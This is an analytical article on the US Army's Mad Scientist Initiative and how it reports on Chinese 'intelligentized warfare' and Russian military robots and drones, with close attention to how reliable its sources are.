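# The US Army's Mad Scientist Initiative on Chinese and Russian Military AI

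## What the Mad Scientist Initiative is and where its knowledge of China and Russia comes from

The Mad Scientist Initiative is a small US Army intelligence programme that studies the future of war and publishes its work openly. It has run a blog, the Mad Scientist Laboratory, since 2017 and a podcast, The Convergence, since January 2020. Together they provide an ongoing account of how China and Russia intend to use artificial intelligence (AI) in war, including to speed up commanders' decisions, run robots and drones, and influence an enemy's soldiers and public. The initiative's staff write only part of this material. Much of it comes from civilian researchers who read Chinese or Russian and work from journals, speeches and newspapers, so its value to Army readers depends heavily on how much published texts can reveal about militaries that keep their plans secret.

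### Origins and purpose

The programme first ran from 2000 to 2010. According to GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?*, it stopped because of the continual deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which trained soldiers and wrote their manuals, relaunched it in 2015 under its intelligence staff, the G-2. In early 2018 the team had five people, a mix of civil servants and contractors under Lee Grubbs, a retired military intelligence officer who saw its role as connecting the Army with experts elsewhere.

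The search for outsiders came from a distrust of the Army's own habits of thought. In May 2016 AUSA, the Association of the United States Army, argued that the Army needed unfamiliar partners to overcome "blind spots and groupthink". It borrowed the statistician Nassim Taleb's idea of the black swan, an event that organisations fail to plan for because it looks improbable, but that has disproportionate effects when it happens. Grubbs said that most of the knowledge the Army would need lay outside the Department of Defense. In an account of one conference on the news site MilitarySpot, Matt Santaspirt, who was the initiative's deputy director by 2026, described the approach as bringing in experts to "disrupt" the Army's assumptions. Grubbs also toyed with recruiting a resident contrarian for the blog, which later ran a series called "Tenth Man" that challenged common assumptions about future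 war.

The conferences that AUSA listed for 2015 and 2016 dealt with disruptive technology, soldiers' physical and mental performance, and fighting in megacities, not with China or Russia. AI and future enemies became prominent in 2017, when the initiative held one conference on robotics and AI with Georgia Tech and another, "The Enemy after Next", with NASA's Langley Research Center (U.S. Army, 2018). The second conference produced a forecast that the next fight would pit electrons against electrons and the one after it algorithm against algorithm. The Army also credited the 2017 conferences with helping to shape its Robotics and Autonomy Strategy.

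The Army closed TRADOC on 26 September 2025, after 52 years (Borgeson, 2025, *Turning the page*). Six days later it opened the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) in Austin, Texas. The new command combined TRADOC with the seven-year-old Army Futures Command, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. The initiative now belongs to the T2COM G-2.

### What it publishes

By 12 November 2026 the blog had reached post 598, an average of a little over one a week for nine years. Posts usually open with an editor's note that introduces the writer and tells soldiers why the subject matters. Three posts from that autumn, all by Kunal Chauhan, who came to the initiative as a student intern, show the range of material. *592. Sabotage as a Service* (Chauhan, 2026) presented work on Russian sabotage in Europe by an in-house analyst, Dorsel "Flip" Boyer of the T2COM G-2. In October, *595. The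 Evolution of the Loop* (Chauhan, 2026) introduced an essay by two outside contributors, James Giordano and Elise Annett, on how commanders can keep control when AI shortens the time for a decision. In November, *598. Mobilizing Cyber Power* (Chauhan, 2026) summarised a talk on China's cyber militias that Kieran Green, who spent more than ten years as a Chinese-linguist analyst, gave in the initiative's monthly speaker series.

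The Army Mad Scientist Initiative's podcast, *The Convergence*, had reached its 119th episode by April 2026. On its page, the staff promise "divergent viewpoints" and challenges to assumptions. Guests have included generals, wargame designers, technology investors and many think-tank researchers. The initiative's conferences are unclassified, so the staff can stream them. In 2018, a typical one had about 125 invited attendees and some 500 online viewers. The initiative also runs writing contests, including one for science fiction in 2019 and one with a class of senior sergeants in 2021. Entries end up on the All Partners Access Network (APAN), a Defense Department site for sharing material with outsiders. An anthology of the blog has been downloaded 1,924 times there, and several of the essays beside it between 140 and 370 times each. Those figures leave out people who read the blog itself,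 but they suggest a specialist audience.

Blog posts carry a disclaimer that their views do not necessarily reflect those of the Army, its parent department or T2COM, and the podcast's hosts read out a similar one. The disclaimers are accurate, but a reader could infer more separation from the Army's official analysis than there is. Ian Sullivan, a frequent contributor to the blog, was also senior adviser for analysis in the TRADOC G-2, responsible for the analysis and narrative with which the Army explains its operational environment (its term for the conditions, adversaries and technologies its forces will face). His biography appears in the notes to The Convergence's *47. How China Fights* (2021). Show notes also tend to end with links to the G-2's official products, including the Army's manual on Chinese tactics.

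Some of those products are closed to the public. According to the notes for The Convergence's *119. No Winning Without Fighting* (2026), readers need a Common Access Card, the military's identity card, to see the G-2's running estimates of the war in Ukraine. Soldiers can therefore see much about Russia that the initiative's civilian readers cannot.

### From a Chinese text to an Army reader

Post 199 on the blog, "'Intelligentization' and a Chinese Vision of Future War", is a good example of how a finding passes from one source to another, in this case in four steps. The post is about intelligentized warfare, the Chinese military's term for a coming stage of war that AI will shape.

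1. Chinese military writers set out their views on future war, in Chinese and mainly for Chinese readers.
2. An analyst picks up that writing for *OE Watch*, a periodical from the Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, whose staff and contributors comb foreign publications and explain in English what they find.
3. The Mad Scientist staff take an excerpt from the *OE Watch* article and publish it on the blog.
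4. They add an editor's note, and in it they quote testimony that Elsa Kania, a specialist on Chinese military technology, gave in 2019 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress.

A soldier who reads the post therefore gets the Chinese original at third hand, framed by someone who did not write it. Meaning can be lost along the way even if nobody does anything wrong. The *OE Watch* analyst chooses one text out of many, presumably a striking one. Translation blurs the difference between an order, a forecast and a hope, since all three can come out in English as "the PLA will" (the PLA is the People's Liberation Army, the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party). The excerpt is shorter than the article, and it tends to leave out the dull details a specialist would ask for first: who the Chinese author was, what post he held, and whose views, if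 anyone's, the journal represents.

The quotation from Kania helps here because it lets a reader compare one article with the judgement of someone who has read a great many. It also means the post relies on Kania's reputation as well as on the Chinese text.

### The people who do the reading

Kania made that reputation with a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) uses open-source Chinese-language documents to reconstruct how Chinese strategists thought about AI and which military uses they had in mind. Kania had studied in Beijing on a US government scholarship and by 2021 was a doctoral candidate at Harvard. The initiative has made Kania a "proclaimed Mad Scientist", an honorary title for outside contributors, and counts Kania among the blog's valued writers.

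The December 2021 episode on how China fights featured three more people who read Chinese. Kevin Pollpeter, a linguist by training, works at CNA, a research organisation with long ties to the US Navy, and is best known for his work on China's space programme. Amanda Kerrigan, also at CNA, studies Chinese developments in AI. She took a master's degree at Fudan University in Shanghai and lived for a total of four years in mainland China and Taiwan. Peter Wood, then at the consultancy Blue Path Labs, had edited *China Brief*, a journal that covers Chinese politics and military affairs.

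The initiative draws on fewer experts for Russia than for China. Samuel Bendett of CNA has been the blog's main writer on Russian military robots, working from the Russian-language press, official statements and manufacturers' descriptions of their own machines. Margarita Konaev, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was the second guest on the podcast, The Convergence, according to its *Latest Episodes* page.

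Howard Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, explained on the podcast how the reading works, which he calls discourse analysis. He first identifies which channels carry information up to the Communist Party's leaders and which carry their guidance down. Then he looks for changes over time in what those channels carry.

Wang's example was hybrid warfare, the mixing of military force with political, economic and other means. In 2021 the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published an article defining it as warfare in which regular troops would play only a supporting role. Wang gave the article weight because it ran in a column, dating from 2017, with a mandate to work out how China could prevail against "the strong enemy", which he reads as a euphemism for the United States. From late 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had gone badly, he saw official outlets add amphibious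 landings and urban combat to the list of military tasks. In 2023 a Chinese general spoke of a "new form of hybrid warfare" without explaining what was new about it, so Wang inferred the meaning from the timing.

The first part of that is well supported, because when several official outlets change their wording within a year or so, the institution's thinking has probably changed. The reading of the general's remark is an informed guess, and Wang presented it as one. He also told his hosts that the PLA appeared to have taken the lesson about American tactics in Ukraine seriously, but that he could not say whether it was right.

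### What published texts can and cannot show

Wang's care about where a text appeared matters because much Chinese writing on AI and war has little official standing. Bassler and Noon (2021) noted that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization or a formal plan for it. They called the theorists' writings "not authoritative" but still a useful glimpse of ambitions. One of those theorists expected *Star Wars* to "become a reality". An officer who writes that way may be drawing on a real programme, seeking a budget or a promotion, or repeating something he read in an American journal, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the text alone. Russian sources pose a similar problem, since a firm that describes its new combat robot is usually trying to sell it.

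Fully official texts can also mislead, as Green's talk on cyber militias showed. These militias are formal units of China's armed forces, which local military offices raise from civilian technology workers. The regulations make them look uniform across the country, but each office has to fill its quota from whoever lives nearby. In Beijing or Hangzhou it can recruit elite security researchers. In a poor rural province, Green said, the "cyber militia" may be a few local IT workers whose only wartime use would be keeping the telephones running.

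The supply of good texts is also shrinking. Lyle Morris, a veteran of dozens of unclassified wargames, complained in July 2026 that analysts increasingly infer Chinese strategy from badly outdated doctrinal books. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) recounts that Chinese regulators issued rules in February 2025 restricting what anyone may post online about weapons tests, exercises, deployments and the undisclosed structure of units. As a result, he argued, reasonable analysts reach different conclusions, while weaker ones "mirror-image", assuming the PLA would do what Americans would do.

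Morris has little use for *PLA Daily*, where Wang found his evidence, because he finds such sources either vague about the wartime use of new technology or full of political jargon. They disagree less than it seems, because they are asking different questions. Morris wants to know how Chinese forces would respond to a particular American move, which he cannot learn from a newspaper column. Wang is studying how an idea has changed inside the party, and he can use the jargon as evidence of that change. Most of what the initiative publishes on Chinese AI is better suited to Wang's kind of question. It is decent evidence of what Chinese officers are writing and studying, but much weaker evidence of what a Chinese brigade could do next year.

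Chinese military writing on AI continues to appear. *Chinese military confirms AI's leading role in future wars* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report from August, described new articles in the leading journal *China Military Science*, one of them by the major general who directs the PLA's Army Engineering University. The general wanted algorithms to draw up optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, but this is still a proposal.

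The circle of sources is also small. Kania was one of seven people interviewed for the December 2021 podcast on how China fights, and the reading list in the show notes linked to post 199, where the editor's note quoted Kania again. A soldier who followed the link might think that an interview, an Army periodical and congressional testimony all agreed, although the interview and the testimony both came from Kania. The *OE Watch* article drew on Chinese writing of its own, so the agreement carries some weight. But before treating it as confirmation, a reader would need to know whether Kania and the *OE Watch* analyst had relied on the same few Chinese authors.

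The careers overlap too. Wang once worked on the staff of the commission that heard Kania's testimony, and he later spent a year, from 2024 to 2025, on loan to the Pentagon's China policy office. These people come from outside the Army, but they are not outsiders in Washington. The initiative set out to escape groupthink, but a small group of linguists can also develop groupthink.

The case for relying on public sources is that other people can dispute the conclusions. A classified estimate may well be better informed, but an instructor can't give it to a class without clearances, and an outside scholar can't point out a mistranslation. Anyone who reads Chinese can look up the column that Wang relies on and tell him he has misjudged it. Allies, congressional staffers and students can use the same material, and one of the two people who interviewed Wang was an undergraduate. In practice, few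 Army readers know Chinese, so the checking is left to the same small group of specialists. Morris proposes that the government, perhaps through the Library of Congress, resume publishing translations of foreign military texts, as its Foreign Broadcast Information Service once did. Those translations would help the initiative's readers more than another podcast interview would.

Researchers can also interview people who have dealt with the PLA. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a November 2026 study of the PLA's readiness, supplemented translated documents with first-hand accounts from military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere, who had dealt with Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. Such accounts are useful as evidence of how units behave, where doctrine is weakest as evidence. But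 most of those witnesses did not want to be named, so readers cannot check their accounts as they can check a newspaper column.

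## China's idea of intelligentized warfare

PLA writers describe intelligentized warfare as war in which AI shapes how commanders decide, how weapons find and hit targets, and how each side tries to influence the other's judgement. Chinese leaders present it as the third stage of a modernization meant to produce a world-class military by mid-century. The officers and scholars who write about the idea disagree on some important points, including how much people will still control.

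### Three stages of modernization

In 2020 Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the commission that commands the PLA, summed up the programme as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), explains the terms. (Its lead author is Austin Horng-En Wang, not Howard Wang, the podcast guest.) Mechanization means equipping the force with weapons as good and as numerous as those of other major militaries. Informatization means connecting weapons and sensors over networks and turning what they pick up into digital data. By the intelligentization stage, the force has more data than people can handle, so it uses AI to sort the data, speed up decisions and automate some weapons.

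A strike on an enemy destroyer shows the difference. The example is hypothetical, and a real force would mix the stages.

| Stage | Finding the ship | Deciding what to do | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanized | An aircraft's crew spots the ship and radios its position | A commander plots it on a chart and picks one of his own units | A crew moves within range and aims the weapon |
| Informatized | Satellites, aircraft and coastal radars feed a shared picture, which analysts interpret | Staff officers compare reports and choose a unit, perhaps from another service | A precision missile flies to coordinates sent over the network |
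| Intelligentized | Software merges the feeds, identifies the ship and predicts its course | Software compares the available weapons and proposes or makes the assignment | Missiles and drones divide up the targets and adjust in flight, with varying human supervision |

The last row follows Chinese writing fairly closely. In January 2025 two writers from an air defence brigade in the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described a method they called "order assignment". Headquarters would publish a live list of targets instead of deciding in advance which unit attacks what. Software would estimate the damage each available weapon could do and assign the attacks, much as a taxi app assigns rides to drivers.

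Intelligentization, as these writers use the word, concerns the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, so it means more than adding AI to an existing weapon. A missile that recognises ships better, for example, could fit into an informatized force without changing how anyone commands.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, surveyed 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020 and found that most never explicitly defined intelligentized warfare. The writers described it as a new stage of war based on AI and autonomy, combining human and machine intelligence and extending to every military activity. A description this broad makes it hard to say what would count as failure. The PLA could put AI into warehouses and training courses, as it is doing, and call itself intelligentized without being able to carry out the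 strike in the last row.

### When Xi adopted the idea

Kania and Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, disagree about when the idea reached the top of the party. Kania says Xi called for military intelligentization at the party congress of October 2017. Takagi says in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that the 2017 congress did not mention the concept, and that Xi used the word three times at the next congress, in 2022.

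Kania is right. In the Chinese text of Xi's 2017 report, which the think tank CSIS hosts with an English version, the section on the armed forces contains the phrase *jiakuai junshi zhinenghua fazhan*, literally "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The English version translates this as "speed up development of intelligent military" and informatization as "IT application", so a reader who searches that section for "intelligentization" or "informatization" will find neither. This may have misled Takagi, but that is a guess.

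The error doesn't undermine his reading of later articles, but it makes a policy that began in 2017 look as if it started in 2022. The 2017 text also shows that the stages overlap. Xi expected the PLA to have only "basically" achieved mechanization by 2020, and he called for the third stage before the first was complete.

### What the blog told its readers

Post 199 described intelligentization as the use of AI in military planning, in commanding operations and in software that helps commanders make decisions. It also repeated a claim that the PLA was using AI to open a cognitive domain of warfare, consisting of people's perceptions and decisions.

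The post was probably based on a Chinese article that The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* also described. The article had run in several Chinese government journals and predicted that human fighters would gradually disappear from the front line. The National Interest's headline also called humans obsolete, which goes further than most Chinese writers do. Soldiers can leave the front line while officers remain in charge, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most writers expected people to stay in command, especially of strategy, with looser control over machines in individual fights. Only a minority thought machines would eventually replace people altogether.

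That majority is hard to weigh, because many of these writers seemed to be following Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars, and an officer has little to gain by contradicting it in print. Some of the articles Takagi read instead described a gradual handover to AI. A language model would first advise the commander, for instance by finding similar battles in history, and later draft whole operational plans. Finally, AI would dominate decisions from planning through combat.

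The claim about the cognitive domain also needs correcting, because armies were working in this domain long before AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes the domain, as the PLA understands it, as the emotions, perceptions, beliefs, values and reasoning that shape decisions. PLA writers mention radio, television and newspapers as earlier tools for influencing these. AI makes it easier to fit a message to a particular audience. It also gives an attacker another target, since the attacker can deceive an enemy who relies on software through its data. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found Chinese writers interested in that kind of deception.

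Kania, whom the post quoted, attributed the PLA's strong interest in AI to the chance to overtake the US military, which it had spent decades trying to catch. The United States had the early lead in the technologies of information-age war, but Kania argued in 2017 that the lead in AI could remain contested. The title of Kania's report, *Battlefield Singularity*, refers to the point, which some Chinese strategists expect, at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. Kania repeated the argument about overtaking in the 2019 testimony and in a 2021 article, while also naming obstacles such as the shortage of suitable people and data.

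More recent Chinese writing supports both points. A professor at China's National University of Defense Technology wrote in 2025 of "a new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries, this time in China's favour. Meanwhile, the PLA researchers whom Wang and colleagues reviewed were still complaining about scarce data and commanders who did not understand AI.

Later blog posts applied the idea to unmanned combat (post 285), operations in cities (post 306) and drones (post 352). Chinese researchers at the same university predicted in 2024 that unmanned systems would first match crewed ones in number and later become the "main actors" in war.

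Post 463 covers the Strategic Support Force, which was the PLA branch responsible for space, cyber, electronic and psychological operations. In 2021 Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought that growing interest in cognitive warfare might give the force a larger role. That interest continued, but the PLA dissolved the force in April 2024. In the same restructuring it created an Information Support Force, which Xi described as a pillar of the military's network information system.

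### How Chinese the idea is

The blog called intelligentization "uniquely Chinese", which is true of the word but not of most of the idea. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the United States had built its own strategy around learning systems, human-machine teams and autonomous weapons, and these plans intensified China's effort. In May 2017, five months before Xi's speech, the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said that AI might change the nature of war. To explain why speed matters, PLA writers often use the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which a US Air Force colonel, John Boyd, devised. Bassler and Noon wondered whether China was on the verge of a military revolution or merely "stumbling along" a path that the Americans had taken after the Cold War. Wang and colleagues, after reading far more recent material, concluded that the PLA's interests in AI do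 not differ markedly from those of other countries.

Some of the reasons for the effort are more distinctively Chinese. PLA writers see AI as a rare historic chance to leap past the United States, and they tie it to a national economic programme. The PLA also wants AI for internal security, and has asked for surveillance and propaganda tools for Tibet.

Analysts often add that the PLA wants AI to make up for weak officers. The PLA's own phrase for this weakness is the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues state this motive for using AI as fact. But Pollpeter and Kerrigan looked for the argument in their 52 articles and found it in none, and Wang and colleagues list making up for weak officers as a possible use of AI to watch. The inference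 is reasonable, but there is less Chinese evidence for it than its popularity suggests.

A US officer who has struggled to get two services' computers to exchange data already understands much of why intelligentization is difficult, but the blog's phrase could lead an Army reader to treat the subject as exotic.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement notices add to the evidence from officers' articles by showing what the PLA was willing to pay for. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (public notices inviting companies to bid) that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests from a larger collection using keywords and a language model, which also translated them. They then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese. Their February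 2026 paper covers command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and mostly leaves robots and vehicles for later papers.

Many of the requests would help with the destroyer. The PLA wanted software to combine readings from different sensors, track ships, recognise submarines from sonar and improve torpedo homing. It also asked for algorithms to calculate satellite orbits. One notice was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne machines at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking, the steps existing AI handles best.

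The PLA was just as specific about the cognitive tools it wanted. One request described a system that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library", which an operator could use to put one person's face on another or generate whole scenes. Other requests were for tools to detect such fakes, map online communities and model how a rumour spreads.

The total of 9,000 notices probably includes some for ordinary information technology, because Probasco and colleagues counted any notice that might involve collecting, processing or labelling data. None was for a major weapon system. Many were for small sums, often with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments. The researchers did not count requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so the emphasis they report on the sea or space is an informed impression.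 They cannot say which projects produced anything that works. Outsiders cannot easily check this work, because the notices have gone offline and the researchers leave out references to individual documents due to their sensitivity.

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in newspapers and in 16 journals where PLA researchers publish. For some, they could see only the abstract. They found technical work on nearly every link of the kill chain, including spotting small objects from drones, recognising aircraft by their flight patterns, steering missiles, and dividing targets among a swarm.

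Evidence of actual use was much patchier. Units in several regions reported using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, and there was plenty of coverage of its use in training. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of speeding up the OODA loop and of machines that coordinate with one another, both central to intelligentized warfare. They mention a state television programme from January 2026, after their review period, in which researchers tested swarm software on real aircraft and one operator was said to control more than 200 drones. This went beyond theory, but it was a demonstration chosen for television, and the drones were not jammed or shot at.

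The PLA is researching the strike in the last row of the table and buying some of the components for it. The public evidence does not show that the PLA can carry out such a strike against an enemy who fights back.

### Chinese doubts

The PLA's own experts know much of this. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published in 2024, drew on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about the obstacles to military AI. Those articles predate the current generation of language models, and by 2024 the PLA was asking contractors for systems built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese firm founded in 2023. Even with better models, authors in the RAND sample still worried in 2024 and 2025 that they lacked real data on underwater detection and air combat. They proposed filling the gap with more exercises and synthetic data, since the PLA last fought a major war in 1979 and cannot easily collect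 real data.

Takagi asked whether the PLA was fooling itself about AI. He read about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 dealt with military AI. Forty discussed commanders' decisions, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 cognitive operations and 10 battlefield awareness. He found the writers "deeply aware" of the dangers, including weapons that escape control, biased training data, enemy deception and crises that move faster than political leaders can. They were betting on AI anyway because they expected it to create new forms of war in which many old problems would no longer matter. People sometimes cite Takagi as saying that the PLA overestimates AI, but that summary omits the writers' awareness of the dangers and their reason for accepting them.

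One article compared this with London's horse manure, a problem that seemed insoluble until cars replaced horses. The comparison suits war poorly, because an enemy will study the PLA's software and feed it false signals. As a warning, Takagi cites the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who thought that bombing alone would win wars. But he also cites the German armoured forces of 1940, which had fewer and worse tanks than the French army but beat it because they had worked out a new way of using them. He worries that the PLA could be wrong about much of AI and still find one such method first.

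Takagi found many articles that discussed escalation and loss of control, while the RAND researchers found little attention to either and suggested a possible blind spot. The most likely explanation is that they read different kinds of sources. Takagi used the theory pages of a newspaper, where officers debate the nature of war. Most of the RAND journals are technical, and an engineer writing about formation control has no reason to discuss nuclear crises. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's older sample supports Takagi, since some of those writers thought that AI would make first strikes easier and war more likely. Officers have clearly thought about the danger, but it is unknown whether the engineers who build the systems have designed against it.

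### The cognitive domain after Ukraine

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some Chinese writers hoped that cognitive warfare could break an enemy's will and achieve Sun Tzu's ideal of winning without fighting. The December 2021 podcast on how China fights dates from that period. When Howard Wang appeared on the podcast in April 2026, he thought the war had led the PLA to see cognitive warfare more as a way to support fighting than to replace it. He cited changes in official outlets' wording after the invasion went badly.

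Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI-enabled psychological warfare as a decisive way to reach political goals without open conflict. This conflicts less with Howard Wang's view than it seems to, because Wang is discussing what happens if psychological pressure fails and the PLA has to land troops. In peacetime, China does use these methods by themselves against Taiwan, for example by publishing the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers.

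If he is right, some of the AI tools for the cognitive domain should appear among ordinary units close to the fighting. The requests from 2023 and 2024 are ambiguous evidence of this. The PLA asked for portable deepfake equipment to work alongside translating loudspeakers, vehicle-mounted speakers and drones that address crowds. Troops entering a hostile city could use this equipment, but so could the security forces in Tibet, where the PLA also wanted portable deepfake systems.

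## Russian military robots and the limits of their autonomy

Russian claims about military AI are easier to check than Chinese ones because Russia has used its robots and drones in war, first in Syria and then in Ukraine. Samuel Bendett described their failures on the blog in 2018, when Russia's armed ground robots depended on a human operator and an unreliable radio link. By late 2025, Russia was probably flying small attack drones that found their own targets. These drones were very unlike the large, expensive machines Bendett had written about.

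### Remote control, automation and autonomy

People use "robot" both for machines that need an operator's constant control and for machines that need no operator after launch. The simplest way to tell them apart is to see what happens when the radio link fails.

The operator of a remote-controlled robot steers it and fires its weapons over a communications link, and loses control of it if the link fails. The Uran-9, a tracked ground robot the size of a small tank, worked this way in Syria.

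With automation, a person makes the choices and the machine carries out a fixed step. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS study (Bondar, 2026), gives the example of the Molniya, a cheap attack drone with a foam and plywood airframe. The operator picks a target and locks the drone's camera onto it. If jamming then cuts the link, software keeps steering towards the same moving patch of contrast, though it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

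Autonomy means the machine works out for itself how to do a task, such as finding a route or choosing a target. The V2U, another small attack drone, searches for targets with a camera and an onboard computer. The latest versions Ukraine has recovered had no modem for remote control.

A machine can be autonomous in one task and not in another. According to the Modern War Institute's *Bureaucrat’s Gambit*, the Marker, a three-ton experimental ground robot, could supposedly choose its own route to a point its operator had set. This does not show whether the robot or a human would choose its targets.

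Announcements often don't distinguish remote-controlled robots from autonomous ones. In March 2018 Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, said that serial production of "combat robots" might start that year. *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots* (Bendett, 2018) reported that, when asked about remote-controlled combat machines, he implied that the armed forces already had them. So the "robots" may well have been remote-controlled vehicles. The blog's headlines could also mislead. Post 120, also by Bendett, was titled "Autonomous Robotic Systems in the Russian Ground Forces", although the Uran-9, the best known of those systems, needed an operator.

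Video evidence is also inconclusive. The maker of the Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, reported that one had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, which seemed to suggest that software had guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 carried a 30 mm cannon and machine guns. Its designers meant it to fight in teams of three or four, with operators up to three kilometres away, or six kilometres for a whole team. After a deputy defence minister confirmed that Russia had tried it in Syria, *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018, blog post 63) described what had gone wrong. The details came from Andrei Anisimov, a senior research officer at a defence ministry institute, who had presented them at a Russian conference that April.

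Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the robot only from 300 to 500 metres away, as little as a tenth of the intended range. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. At that distance, operators are in much the same danger as the soldiers the robot was meant to replace, and commanders cannot plan an attack that depends on a gun that may stop responding for 90 minutes.

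The vehicle had many other problems. Its cannon fired late or failed to fire, and worked only when the vehicle was standing still. Its sights could identify targets no more than two kilometres away, and its rollers and suspension springs were unreliable. Greater autonomy would have helped with the lost links, but not with the mechanical faults.

Anisimov concluded that operators of ground robots, watching many cameras from a distance, might not understand what was happening in time to respond. He thought such robots would be unable to fight effectively in ordinary combat for the next 10 to 15 years. He suggested using them once, against a fixed and well-defended position, with repair crews nearby and other troops alongside. He thought they should never fight alone, because a breakdown could wreck the mission.

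Bendett was somewhat cautious about the report, adding "if true", and one listed fault involved interference on a "test range", so some of the problems may not have appeared in combat. But a ministry researcher had little reason to invent defects in a weapon the ministry had been promoting. Some of the evidence was also already public. An earlier Russian video showed the Uran-9 on an open field, firing its machine guns while moving but its cannon only when parked.

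### Bendett's forecast and the Era technopark

In January 2020 the blog published Bendett's forecast for the coming decade as post 204. Bendett (2020), in *Major Trends in Russian Military Unmanned Systems Development for the Next Decade*, identified three trends:

- Russia would develop and use more unmanned systems for combat, adding armed machines to the drones it already flew for reconnaissance.
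- It would gradually move from manual control towards full autonomy, perhaps with limited AI. Bendett thought that the full version might elude Russian designers for the whole decade, but that the ministry would push for partial results sooner.
- It would try to profit from foreign demand, as more militaries bought unmanned systems in place of costlier crewed ones. CNA's *Samuel Bendett*, a page that collects his published comments, quotes this part of the post.

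The aircraft he listed under the first trend were mostly large: the heavy Okhotnik combat drone, the Orion, the Forpost, the Korsar and the long-range Altius. All were still several years from possible purchase.

Bendett expected new state institutions to do much of the work. One was the Advanced Research Foundation, roughly Russia's equivalent of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The foundation helped develop the Marker as a test bed for ground robots and drones working together. Another was Era, which Bendett described to Mind Matters (2020) as a 75-acre military research campus on the Black Sea coast. The blog devoted a post (77) in the "Tenth Man" series to Era.

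There were good reasons to doubt that Era would succeed. Russia had launched its own version of Silicon Valley in 2010, and the American Foreign Policy Council judged that the effort had "fizzled out". The council said Era might be different because it would be run by defence officials but aim to work like a start-up. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Scientists in Military Uniforms* argued that those officials were the problem. They set out in advance what the research should produce, so scientists would have little freedom to pursue unexpected ideas. Scientists would also have little to gain from such ideas, because the ministry had declared that it would own any invention made at its facilities.

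The war has mostly supported that criticism. None of the four weapons programmes Bondar examines in detail began at Era, and one of the most successful began in garages.

### Two podcasts, eight months apart

The Convergence episode *How Russia Fights* came out in November 2021, three months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Bendett was one of its four guests. The show notes described a "formidable adversary" with a "combat proficient force" that had learned from Syria, Crimea and eastern Ukraine. They also described selective investments in autonomy, robotics and AI that would make Russian firepower more precise, improve decisions, help with supply and protect soldiers.

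The Convergence's *How Russia Fights 2.0* (2022) returned to the subject on 21 July, five months into the war. Bendett and two other guests came back, and two retired US brigadier generals joined them. According to the notes, the episode would address "what we've learned". Bendett had published his own reassessment three weeks earlier.

Bendett (2022), in *To Robot or Not to Robot*, conceded that Russia's use of drones had been weak or absent in the first two months of the war in Ukraine. He traced many of the later losses to training. In the exercises that Russian media described, drones always found the enemy, often called "saboteurs", who rarely tried to stop them. Russian crews had prepared for opponents like those in Syria and then met Ukraine's air defences. By June, Russian units were flying reconnaissance drones almost around the clock, using both military Orlan-10s and civilian models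 from the Chinese firm DJI. Most ground robots were still being tested, apart from a few used for jobs such as clearing mines.

He still concluded that analysts had had "a good grasp" of Russia's commitment to robotics. That is fair, but commitment was easier to judge from Russian newspapers and announcements than combat performance was. An Army reader in November 2021 would have wanted to know whether the drones would work against an enemy who shot back, which an account of a scripted exercise could not show.

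Neither the 2021 show notes nor Bendett's reassessment predicted the attack drone that volunteers designed within two years, which at first cost about $300, or the basic machine vision that later became standard equipment on it.

### AI on cheap drones

The Molniya drone reached the front by May 2024. Civilian engineers and volunteers built the first ones in informal workshops, working closely with the soldiers who used them. Once the design had proved effective, the state paid to expand production. A version with better optics and a satellite link costs around $5,000, a tenth of the usual estimate for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 and about 400 Lancets. These figures don't show how many drones hit their targets, but a drone at a tenth of the price can miss far more often and still be better value.

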